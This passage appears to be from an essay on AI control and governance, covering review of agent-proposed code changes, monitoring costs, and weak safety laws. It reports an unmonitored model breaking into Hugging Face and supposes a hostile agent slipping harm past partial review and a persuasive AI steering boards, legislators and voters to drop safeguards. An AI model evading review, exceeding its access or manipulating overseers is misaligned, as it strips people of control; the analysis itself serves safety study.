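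Release review would be the first control to come under strain. If the agents propose 1,000 changes a day and a careful reading takes 20 minutes, the company needs about 42 full-time reviewers. It could have people review only the changes to folders that affect security or training. If those are 2% of all changes, one reviewer can read them, but a hostile agent will look for ways to cause harm through the other 98%.

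The last row of the table is the weakest. Tests can check that a training run used the approved data, but nobody can yet write a specification for a trustworthy model. The people who approve the run have to rely on their own judgement, and probably on research that AI systems helped to write.

### Pressure from outside the organisation

Companies' owners notice what safeguards cost. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs, so a budget that once paid for 100 training runs now pays for about 83. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. After OpenAI paused some training, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own. Investors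 could reasonably ask why their company should bear a cost that its rival avoids.

A persuasive agent would push in the same direction as the market, so its influence would be hard to detect. If a board drops a safeguard because it is expensive, nobody can easily tell whether the reasons came from an accountant, a competitor's results or an AI that prepared the figures. The design for the research agent fails if the owners vote to abolish it. A contract or law requiring the outside body's consent would prevent the owners from abolishing it alone, but judges and legislators could then be persuaded to change that requirement.

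Existing laws don't go that far. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require AI developers to publish safety frameworks, but the developers still write them. California's law lets a company change its framework and publish the new version, with its reasons, up to 30 days later. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the Californian and European rules, that it will update the document as its processes and the regulations change. Under a rule of slow loosening, a company would have to publish a change at least a month before making it.

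Legislators are harder to isolate than a finance director, since listening to people is their job. An AI could write to them, advise their staff or talk to their voters, using only true statements about jobs and foreign competition. Anthropic reports that the political mood in the United States had already shifted towards competitiveness and growth, without a hostile AI causing it. Developers could at least measure how well their models sway the public before releasing them. But Fortune (2025) reports criticism that OpenAI's 2025 framework no longer requires testing whether models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy, and makes it voluntary instead.

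A legislature has some protections that a company lacks. It has hundreds of members, two chambers in many countries, and opponents who benefit from exposing a bad argument. Those protections depend on people getting their information from different sources. If most members, their advisers and their voters consult the same few AI models, an argument that convinces one person may convince the rest, and a second chamber would add little protection.
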